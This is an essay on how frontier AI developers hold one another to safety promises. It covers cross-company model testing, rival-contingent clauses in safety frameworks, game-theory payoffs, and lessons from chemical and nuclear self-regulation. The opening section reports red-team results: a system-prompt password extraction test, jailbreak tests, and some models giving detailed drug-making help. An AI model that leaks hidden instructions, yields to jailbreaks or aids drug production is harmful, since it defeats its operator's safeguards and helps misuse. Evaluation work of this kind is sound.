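In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests.

The results were mixed, which makes them more believable. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models followed their original instructions very well when a user tried to override them. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got perfect scores on a test in which OpenAI hid a password in the instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaking tests. They also refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas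 o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but gave more false answers.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that, in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse and gave detailed help with making drugs. None of the models from either company seemed seriously misaligned, meaning none showed a strong tendency to pursue harmful aims of its own.

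OpenAI presented the exercise as a way for AI companies to "hold each other accountable". Each company received expert criticism from the other, and the public could read it. But the companies tested only models that were already on the market, so the results could not have delayed a release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 a few weeks before publication and could reply that the new model had improved on several of the problems. Neither company checked whether the other had followed its safety framework. OpenAI also warned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had designed many of its tests around them.

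In 2026 the companies discussed making the arrangement permanent through a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have kept none of the other's data, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary of The Information's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the idea for unknown reasons.

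Ehsan suggested why a company might hesitate to let a rival test its model. The rival would learn where the model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from the rival could also be very expensive if the company released the model anyway and somebody got hurt. Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that the liability "would be enormous". This is speculation about why the deal failed, but liability matters whatever the reason. A rival's warning would have force because an injured person could use it in court, but a company can avoid that risk by never inviting the rival to test.

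### Are rivals good judges?

A company's interest in delaying its competitors is a serious problem when outsiders can't check its claims, for example when it says it has private evidence that a rival's model is dangerous. It matters much less when they can. The same interest also gives the company a motive to read a rival's long system card carefully, which few neutral readers do.

Rivals can also be too lenient. A scandal at one company may lead to rules for all of them, so competitors may prefer to correct a problem privately. But developers don't always oppose regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). A company that wants the same rules for everyone may have a reason to publicise a rival's failures.

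Competitors can test a released model and read its system card, but they don't know which tests the company skipped, what its staff warned about, or how well it protects models it uses only internally. When Anthropic missed its testing deadline in 2024, it found the lapse itself. Competitors will therefore notice a missing document much more reliably than a misleading one.

Defenders of peer pressure point out that the public often can't judge even what it can see. Most people would not know that developers normally publish system cards, or that a dishonesty rate of one in two is a very low bar. Barak's list of companies that published system cards gave reporters a standard for judging xAI. Courts may use such standards too. Wildeford noted that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a safety practice that most developers adopt can become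 evidence against a developer that doesn't follow it.

Competition law limits what rivals can do together. Schnabel and Crane argued that uncertainty about the law could deter legitimate cooperation on security (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026). Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

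In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems. He wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not intend to wait for a waiver. Lehane then disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

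On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The alleged agreement could have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They cited Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Even if the suit fails, it gives lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less about safety cooperation.

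The law is a much smaller obstacle when a company acts alone than when competitors act together. Anthropic can copy a better safeguard from OpenAI, and a researcher can criticise a missing system card, without any agreement between competitors. The legal risk grows when several competitors agree on a penalty, such as refusing to work with a company that breaks its promises. A joint penalty of this kind is also the most obvious thing missing from peer accountability.

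In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow antitrust exemption, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. According to Claims Journal, the Banks–Schiff proposal would let companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. It would not protect companies that jointly punish a rival for ignoring a warning.

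## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Rival developers that agree on safety rules together risk an antitrust suit, but a company can mention its rivals in its own safety framework without anyone's consent. A competitor-contingent clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what other developers do. The company may promise to match a more careful rival, or reserve the right to relax its safeguards once a rival has been careless.

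### OpenAI's permission to loosen

OpenAI put its clause into the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical threshold without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives four conditions:

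1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed in this way.
2. It has assessed that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. (In the framework itself, OpenAI also promises to share information that backs this up.)

The second condition rests on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's unguarded model gives terrorists a 1 per cent chance each year of carrying out a biological attack, and that a second unguarded model would raise this to 1.1 per cent. The second company can truthfully say that it adds only a tenth of a percentage point, although its model is just as dangerous and would have added the full 1 per cent if it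 had come out first. The added risk is small if attackers need only one unguarded model and already have it, but it could be large if the second company has ten times as many users.

The fourth condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, but this minimum drops if another company releases a model with even weaker safeguards. Suppose, on an invented scale of protection from 0 to 10, that OpenAI requires an 8 and a rival releases a similar model at 3. OpenAI could go down to 4. If another company then releases one at 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. OpenAI hasn't specified how far above the rival it must stay, so the only other limit is its own assessment of the overall risk.

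Fortune reported that under the new text OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The clause's effect on OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is less clear. If a rival's conduct allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard standard at that threshold, OpenAI could presumably also end the halt sooner.

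Under another, less noticeable provision of the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It does this as part of an ordinary release, with no duty to announce that a rival affected the decision. A careless competitor could therefore lower OpenAI's standard without OpenAI ever using the clause.

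Google DeepMind and Meta wrote looser equivalents. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it attached no conditions like OpenAI's. In its framework of the same month, Meta reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A careless rival could therefore exempt Meta's model from this rule by releasing a model that creates the same danger first. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework that September to describe explicit decisions about which risks are acceptable, and added a new tier of capability levels in April 2026.

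### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that had reached a capability threshold without the matching safeguards. Anthropic now describes this as a promise to reduce the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did.

That description makes the old policy sound slightly better than it was. Anthropic had already said, in a footnote to the October 2024 version, that it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. But the footnote was an exception to a rule, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

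The old policy had worked while it was practical to follow. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3, which mainly address chemical and biological weapons made by people with fairly modest resources, and found that it could do this alone at reasonable cost. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more and expecting that governments would by then be helping with safeguards too hard for one company.

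Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, with governments prioritising competitiveness and growth. And a single company might find the higher safeguards impossible to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models against theft, which described the strictest level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

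The point about politics is awkward because companies offered voluntary promises to cover the period before regulation arrived, so the public needs those promises more if regulation is further off. But Anthropic had always assumed that governments would take on part of the work at the later thresholds, and a company does little for the public by leaving a promise in place after concluding that it can't fulfil it.

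In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no party can get the result everyone would prefer by acting alone. The public cares about the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak protection, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

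This argument justifies an exception only when competitors are both close behind and careless. It gives no reason to abandon the promise when Anthropic is far ahead, or when its competitors are careful too. Anthropic seems to accept this, because in Appendix A of the new policy it tries to preserve the duty to delay in those two cases.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The July 2026 version of the policy, 3.4, sets out three scenarios:

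| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
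| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defines narrowly. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include AI doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but could not automate AI research, would trigger neither promise. Anthropic separately plans to apply protections at least as strong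 as ASL-3 against that danger, whatever its rivals do.

The table omits the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic has a highly capable model and a competitor with poor safeguards is a few months behind. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in this case, because it is not safely in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. In April 2026 it added that it may consider pausing outside the listed scenarios, and the current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this statement, because it only expresses an attitude.

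Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses also differ in what happens when the company can't tell what its rivals are doing. OpenAI needs proof that a rival has been careless before it can loosen its safeguards, so without that proof they should stay as they are. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has proof that its rivals are far behind or that they are careful. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgment.

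### Publicity where a rule had stood

Anthropic added a procedure for decisions that depend on its rivals' behaviour. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report. In that case, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what Anthropic did to warn the public and press for regulation.

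This is more demanding than a press release admitting that standards have slipped. But someone first has to decide that marginal risk played a "major" role, and the people best placed to decide that are the managers who want approval. They could instead describe the same decision as one in which the model's benefits justify its risks, which is a kind of judgment that every Risk Report contains and that doesn't require a board vote.

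Published goals have replaced the old rule for most other purposes. Anthropic now maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more faults than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep a complete central record of important AI development work and use AI to search it for security threats and misconduct by staff or models. Anthropic will grade its own progress publicly and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it.

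In its Risk Reports, Anthropic similarly promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. It will also describe any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry. Outside experts will review some of the reports.

Under the old policy, a critic could prove that Anthropic had broken its commitment by showing that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic could publish a report stating that its model is dangerous and its safeguards fall short of its own recommendations, and still be keeping its commitment. Any penalty would have to come from readers alarmed by the report. However, the change may make Anthropic's staff more candid about the evidence. When crossing a threshold could stop a product, they had a reason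 to conclude that the model hadn't quite crossed it. They have less reason to do so if admitting it would only embarrass them.

### Two games

Whether a company will keep a costly promise while its rival might not depends on what it stands to gain in each case. Two simple games, with invented payoffs, cover the main possibilities. In both, a company and its rival each decide whether to keep or drop a safety promise, and the rival faces the same payoffs. The first is the prisoner's dilemma again, with slightly different numbers:

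| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Company drops | 4 | 2 |

As before, a company does better by dropping its promise whatever the rival does, by 1 in either column. Trusting the rival doesn't help, because a trustworthy rival is a better one to exploit. Only a penalty changes the result, and if customers, courts or legislators impose one greater than 1 on any company that drops its promise, keeping it becomes the better choice in both columns.

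The second is an assurance game, in which the company would honestly prefer that everyone be careful:

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps | 4 | 1 |
| Company drops | 3 | 2 |

Here a company that expects its rival to keep the promise does best by keeping it too, and a company that expects the rival to drop it does best by dropping it. Let *p* be the probability, in the company's view, that the rival will keep its promise. Keeping then pays 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and dropping pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The company keeps its promise if

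$$1 + 3p > 2 + p, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Two companies that both want to be careful can still drop their promises if each sees only a 40 per cent chance that the other will keep its own. An outside penalty lowers the trust they need. If a company faces a penalty *f* for dropping its promise, it keeps the promise when *p*, the probability it assigns to the other company keeping its own, is greater than (1 − *f*)/2. A penalty of 0.4, which would not change the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, lowers the required probability from 0.5 to 0.3, so these two companies would now keep their promises. If the penalty is above 1, they would keep them without any trust.

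AI executives mostly talk as though they were in the assurance game. In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause on AI development if several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let in independent evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also suggested in an interview that a coordinated plan among the companies might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

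But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things, since it too does better when its rival is careful. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he didn't think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern might be sincere, but noted that his company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down together, the leader would keep its lead. OpenAI's matching offer to let in evaluators is better evidence than any of these statements, because it committed the company to something outsiders can check. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

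### What a clause does to the incentives

If a company's safety promise includes a clause that makes it depend on what a rival does, the company can cite that clause as an excuse for dropping the promise once the rival has dropped its own. Audiences who accept this excuse will punish a company only if it drops its promise while its rival keeps its own.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 on anyone who drops the promise is enough to make a company keep it whatever its rival does. If audiences excuse a company whose rival has also dropped out, the payoff for dropping is 2 in either case, and keeping the promise then depends on trust. The company keeps it only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to keep its own. In the assurance game, a penalty slightly above 1 on every breach also removes the need for trust. If the same penalty falls only on a lone breach, the company keeps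 its promise only if it thinks the rival has at least about a one-in-three chance of keeping its own.

Judged by the incentives, the critics are therefore right to object that these clauses let the least careful company set the standard. In its policy, Anthropic also warns that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it uses this point to argue against one developer pausing alone.

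Defenders of conditional promises use the same games to argue that an unconditional promise gives a company no influence over its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that knows the company will be careful regardless can get 4 by cutting corners and only 3 by being careful. If the company instead promises to be careful only as long as the rival is, the rival gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless, so it has a selfish reason to be careful.

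This only works if the company can catch the rival. Suppose it detects carelessness with probability *d*, in time to respond. A careless rival then expects a payoff of 2*d* + 4(1 − *d*), which is less than 3 only if *d* is more than one half. False alarms make it harder, because the company may punish a careful rival by mistake, leaving it with only 1. With a false alarm rate of *e*, the rival has reason to be careful only if *d* exceeds *e* by more than one half. If the company catches 70 per cent of real lapses but wrongly suspects a careful rival 30 per cent of the time, the difference is only 40 percentage points, so the rival still does better by being careless.

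### Can companies see what their rivals do?

Developers can probably pass that test for missing documents and released models, but almost certainly not for what happens inside a rival's offices.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had focused on the model uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. A competitor assessing OpenAI's safeguards a month earlier could not have known this. Protection against theft is even harder to judge from outside, because publishing the details would help thieves.

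OpenAI's clause is harder to use as an excuse when a careless rival reveals little. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card in 2025 looked like the kind of carelessness OpenAI had in mind when it wrote the clause three months earlier. But to use the clause, OpenAI would have had to confirm rigorously that Grok 4 had reached the High threshold without comparable safeguards, and xAI had published nothing that would help it do so. This difficulty counts in OpenAI's favour, provided that OpenAI takes the requirement for rigorous confirmation seriously.

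A lack of information weakens Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors. The promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor with highly capable models, so one secretive developer is enough to prevent it from applying. Anthropic has recognised the same difficulty in its proposal for a coordinated pause. According to Scientific American, it said that leading developers would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Evaluators working inside several companies might eventually provide this kind of evidence.

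### Has anyone used a clause?

OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and it does not appear to have done so as of December 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic said the situation it had rewritten its policy for had still not arisen. So there is no known case of a company formally lowering its safeguards because a particular rival had lowered theirs.

OpenAI has paused training without making the pause depend on what its competitors did. In August 2026 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The pause followed the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much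 computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* summarised Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. OpenAI paused alone and was preparing to release a Critical model within weeks, so a short pause doesn't have to be ruinous. But two weeks is not much of a test, and a company that stopped for a year while a close competitor carried on could well lose its position, and then its influence over how others behave.

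In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If so, the company can hold back a good deal on its own, and the dispute is about how much it can hold back.

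### The order in which the pledges weakened

Companies began to qualify their pledges before any of them could cite a public case of a rival's recklessness. Anthropic added its footnote in October 2024, Google DeepMind its caveat in February 2025 and OpenAI its clause that April. Anthropic replaced its rule in February 2026, and by July the Future of Life Institute had found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting its framework in August, although OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical threshold.

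The exceptions began with Anthropic, which had published the first safety framework. That doesn't fit the simplest version of the critics' account, in which a reckless company drags down the rest. The exceptions may then have spread by imitation, as the frameworks had. OpenAI's staff knew the version of Anthropic's policy that contained the footnote, because they credited it as a parallel for two of their own reports, and OpenAI's clause follows the same reasoning about a rival without equivalent safeguards. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI may equally well have reached the same conclusion independently, under the same commercial pressure.

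The assurance game suggests how pledges could weaken even if no company has behaved badly. Each company that makes its promise conditional gives the others a reason to lower their estimate of *p*, and a company whose estimate falls below the required level will want an exception too. Anthropic made its revision in response to carelessness that it expected but had not seen. On this view, the clauses do much of their damage when companies write them, so counting how often companies have used them would not measure that damage.

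Both leading companies now say they want common rules. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. Altman and his colleagues propose a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. A law would remove the excuse provided by a clause that depends on competitors' behavior, because a company that broke the law would face the penalty whether or not its rivals had broken it too. Under a shared standard without a penalty, each company would have to guess whether the others would comply.

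## What other industries show about policing themselves

In 1989, some American chemical manufacturers adopted a shared standard with almost no penalty for breaking it. US factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could later check whether the companies that adopted the standard polluted less than those that didn't. Nuclear power companies had set up a much stricter system in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident.

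### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that people who lived far from any plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a programme that its members, about 180 companies, had to adopt.

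Members signed up to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes specified practices rather than results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself once a year. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never removed one.

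King and Lenox compared the emissions reported from 1987 to 1996 by factories of similar size in the same line of business, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Dirtier companies were generally more likely to join, although a few large and fairly clean ones joined too. Members then cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and perhaps a little more slowly.

The whole industry was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members could truthfully say that their emissions were falling, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably hadn't caused the fall. AI companies' safeguards have also improved since 2023, but no similar comparison shows how much their promises contributed.

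Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so differences between members and non-members might reflect the kind of company that joins rather than the programme itself. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger corrected for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with a similar plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions.

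The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013, they estimated that membership cut a plant's chance of an accident by roughly two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that accidents are very expensive for the companies that have them, so companies have good reason to follow one another's advice on preventing them, whereas a company that emits slightly more than it should usually pays nothing. If AI companies are similar, they may be good at helping one another prevent model theft but much worse at stopping one another from skipping tests.

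### Why careless companies join

After an accident, a member of Responsible Care could defend itself by telling a court or a reporter that it had followed the industry's accepted practice. This defense was most useful to the companies most likely to have accidents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident costs a company 100 in lost reputation and that membership of an industry programme halves the damage. A clean company with a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year gains 0.5 from joining, while a dirty one with a 10 per cent chance gains 5. If the paperwork costs 2, only the dirty company joins. Economists call this adverse selection. If inspectors then make members clean up properly, which costs 10, the dirty company leaves too and the programme has no members. Strict rules therefore work only if outsiders value membership much more once it shows that a company is clean, or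 if companies lose enough by staying out.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other American trade programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). They concluded that a programme can avoid attracting the worst performers if it has an explicit penalty for non-compliance, especially expulsion. Four programmes are a small sample, and they came from different industries, so they may have differed in more than their use of expulsion. But the finding raises a concern about the Frontier Model Forum, whose published membership criteria don't mention expulsion.

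The chemical association eventually tightened its rules. In 2002, Terry Yosie, defending the programme in the Duke Chronicle, said it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The association later required outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King said a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

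The two pollution studies used data from before members needed certificates, so they can't show whether certification worked. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the company has procedures and follows them, not that it pollutes less. Similarly, an auditor who checks whether an AI company has followed its safety framework could pass a company whose framework requires very little.

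### A shared reputation

Trade associations rarely volunteer to regulate their own members. In a chapter for the US National Academies, Nash observed that environmental codes had appeared only in industries that citizens and governments saw as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control. Outsiders judge all the companies in such an industry by the conduct of any one, so the companies share a reputation. Researchers compare this reputation to a common pasture because any company can damage it, but none has enough reason to look after it.

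*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examines chemical companies' share prices after accidents. An accident at one company lowered the share prices of uninvolved companies too. These drops became smaller after the industry launched Responsible Care, its self-regulation program.

Investors became less inclined to blame the whole industry even though, in the pollution studies, members cut pollution no faster than other companies during the same period. Investors may have been right to relax, since members seem to have had fewer accidents, but the programme may also have mostly improved the industry's image. King and Lenox had warned that a common standard can work as a "smoke screen", because companies that would otherwise have responded to public pressure in different ways start to look alike. An AI standard that reassured the public too early could similarly weaken the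 pressure that led companies to adopt it.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered expensive changes at plants across the country, including those owned by companies with no connection to Three Mile Island. If a future accident caused more damage than the plant's own insurance covered, the law also required every reactor owner to contribute, up to $63 million per reactor after 1988. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*.

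By the end of 1979 the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Rees describes a system that applies more and more pressure:

1. A team of inspectors, including experienced staff borrowed from other companies' plants, spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work as well as reading the procedures.
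2. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person, and the company has to say how it will fix each problem.
3. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 (the best) to 5.
4. At a private annual meeting, INPO tells the assembled chief executives how each plant did. Those with poor ratings have to sit there while their peers find out.
5. The industry's own insurance company requires its customers to belong to INPO, and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
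6. If a company still doesn't improve, INPO can go to its board of directors or to the NRC, which can shut the plant.

INPO rarely took the last step of showing the NRC its assessment of a plant. King and Lenox reported that it had chosen to do so twice, and that in one case the NRC carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its leadership, which helped to remove its top executives soon afterwards.

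American reactors became more reliable, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. It is hard to tell how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed, because every company joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also tightening its own rules. The results are more encouraging than the chemical industry's, but they come from weaker studies.

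Self-policing was also easier for nuclear companies because most of them were regional monopolies in the 1980s. A company in Georgia lost no customers by showing a company in Illinois how to run a safer plant. Many of their managers and many of INPO's staff had also served in the nuclear navy and already agreed on what a well-run reactor looked like.

### When companies follow through

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the legal side in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). The US Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. A company that used this offer was in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel followed industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which then improved.

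Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were also much less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could usefully supplement ordinary enforcement but not replace it.

The result on threats seems to conflict with King's view, in the Tuck School article, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, but the two can be reconciled. King was describing a standing threat to companies that misbehave, while Short and Toffel found that a promise is less reliable if a company made it to get out of trouble. Such a company has what it wanted as soon as the authorities turn to somebody else, whereas regular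 inspections continue.

For AI, this suggests giving little credit to a pledge a company makes during a scandal unless someone will still be checking on it a year later. It also suggests that self-regulation will have the least effect on the companies that have behaved worst.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

These cases suggest six conditions under which companies can police one another. Nobody has tested the conditions as a set, and only one of the two industries, nuclear power, met all six.

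| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Somebody else inspects the work | Yes | No | Only beginning |
| A poor result costs the company something | Yes | Hardly | Rarely |
| Careless companies can't simply stay out | Yes | No | No |
| A regulator can step in | Yes | Only over breaches of the law | Partly |
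| Companies can share faults without helping a competitor | Yes | Partly | Mostly not |

AI companies have one clear advantage, which is that only a handful of them train frontier models, while Responsible Care had about 180 companies. King and Lenox noted that a small group is more likely to have one or two members who care enough about the common benefit to contribute more than their share. A small group is also easier to watch.

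It is harder to judge how far AI companies share a reputation. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring new rules for all of them. But AI companies have famous brands, and customers who are angry with one can switch to another the same day. Electricity companies could not have gained customers this way after Three Mile Island, but an AI company may lose something from a rival's scandal and still come out ahead.

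Competition also makes it harder to copy INPO's inspections. Its teams included people from other companies' plants, but an AI company that let a rival's engineers in for two weeks would show them its training methods. Independent inspectors could take their place, though they would probably know less about how the newest models are built than the people building them. Inspectors would also need a way to compare companies' safety. The nuclear industry could count emergency shutdowns, but AI companies have no agreed equivalent.

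A poor peer rating might embarrass a chief executive as much in AI as in nuclear power. But an AI company can leave its trade body and keep selling its models, whereas a nuclear company that left INPO, the industry's peer-review body, would have lost its insurance. Nuclear companies also took INPO's warnings seriously because everyone knew the next one would go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When the US government used export controls against Anthropic in 2026, it wasn't responding to a report from the company's peers.

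### The FINRA model

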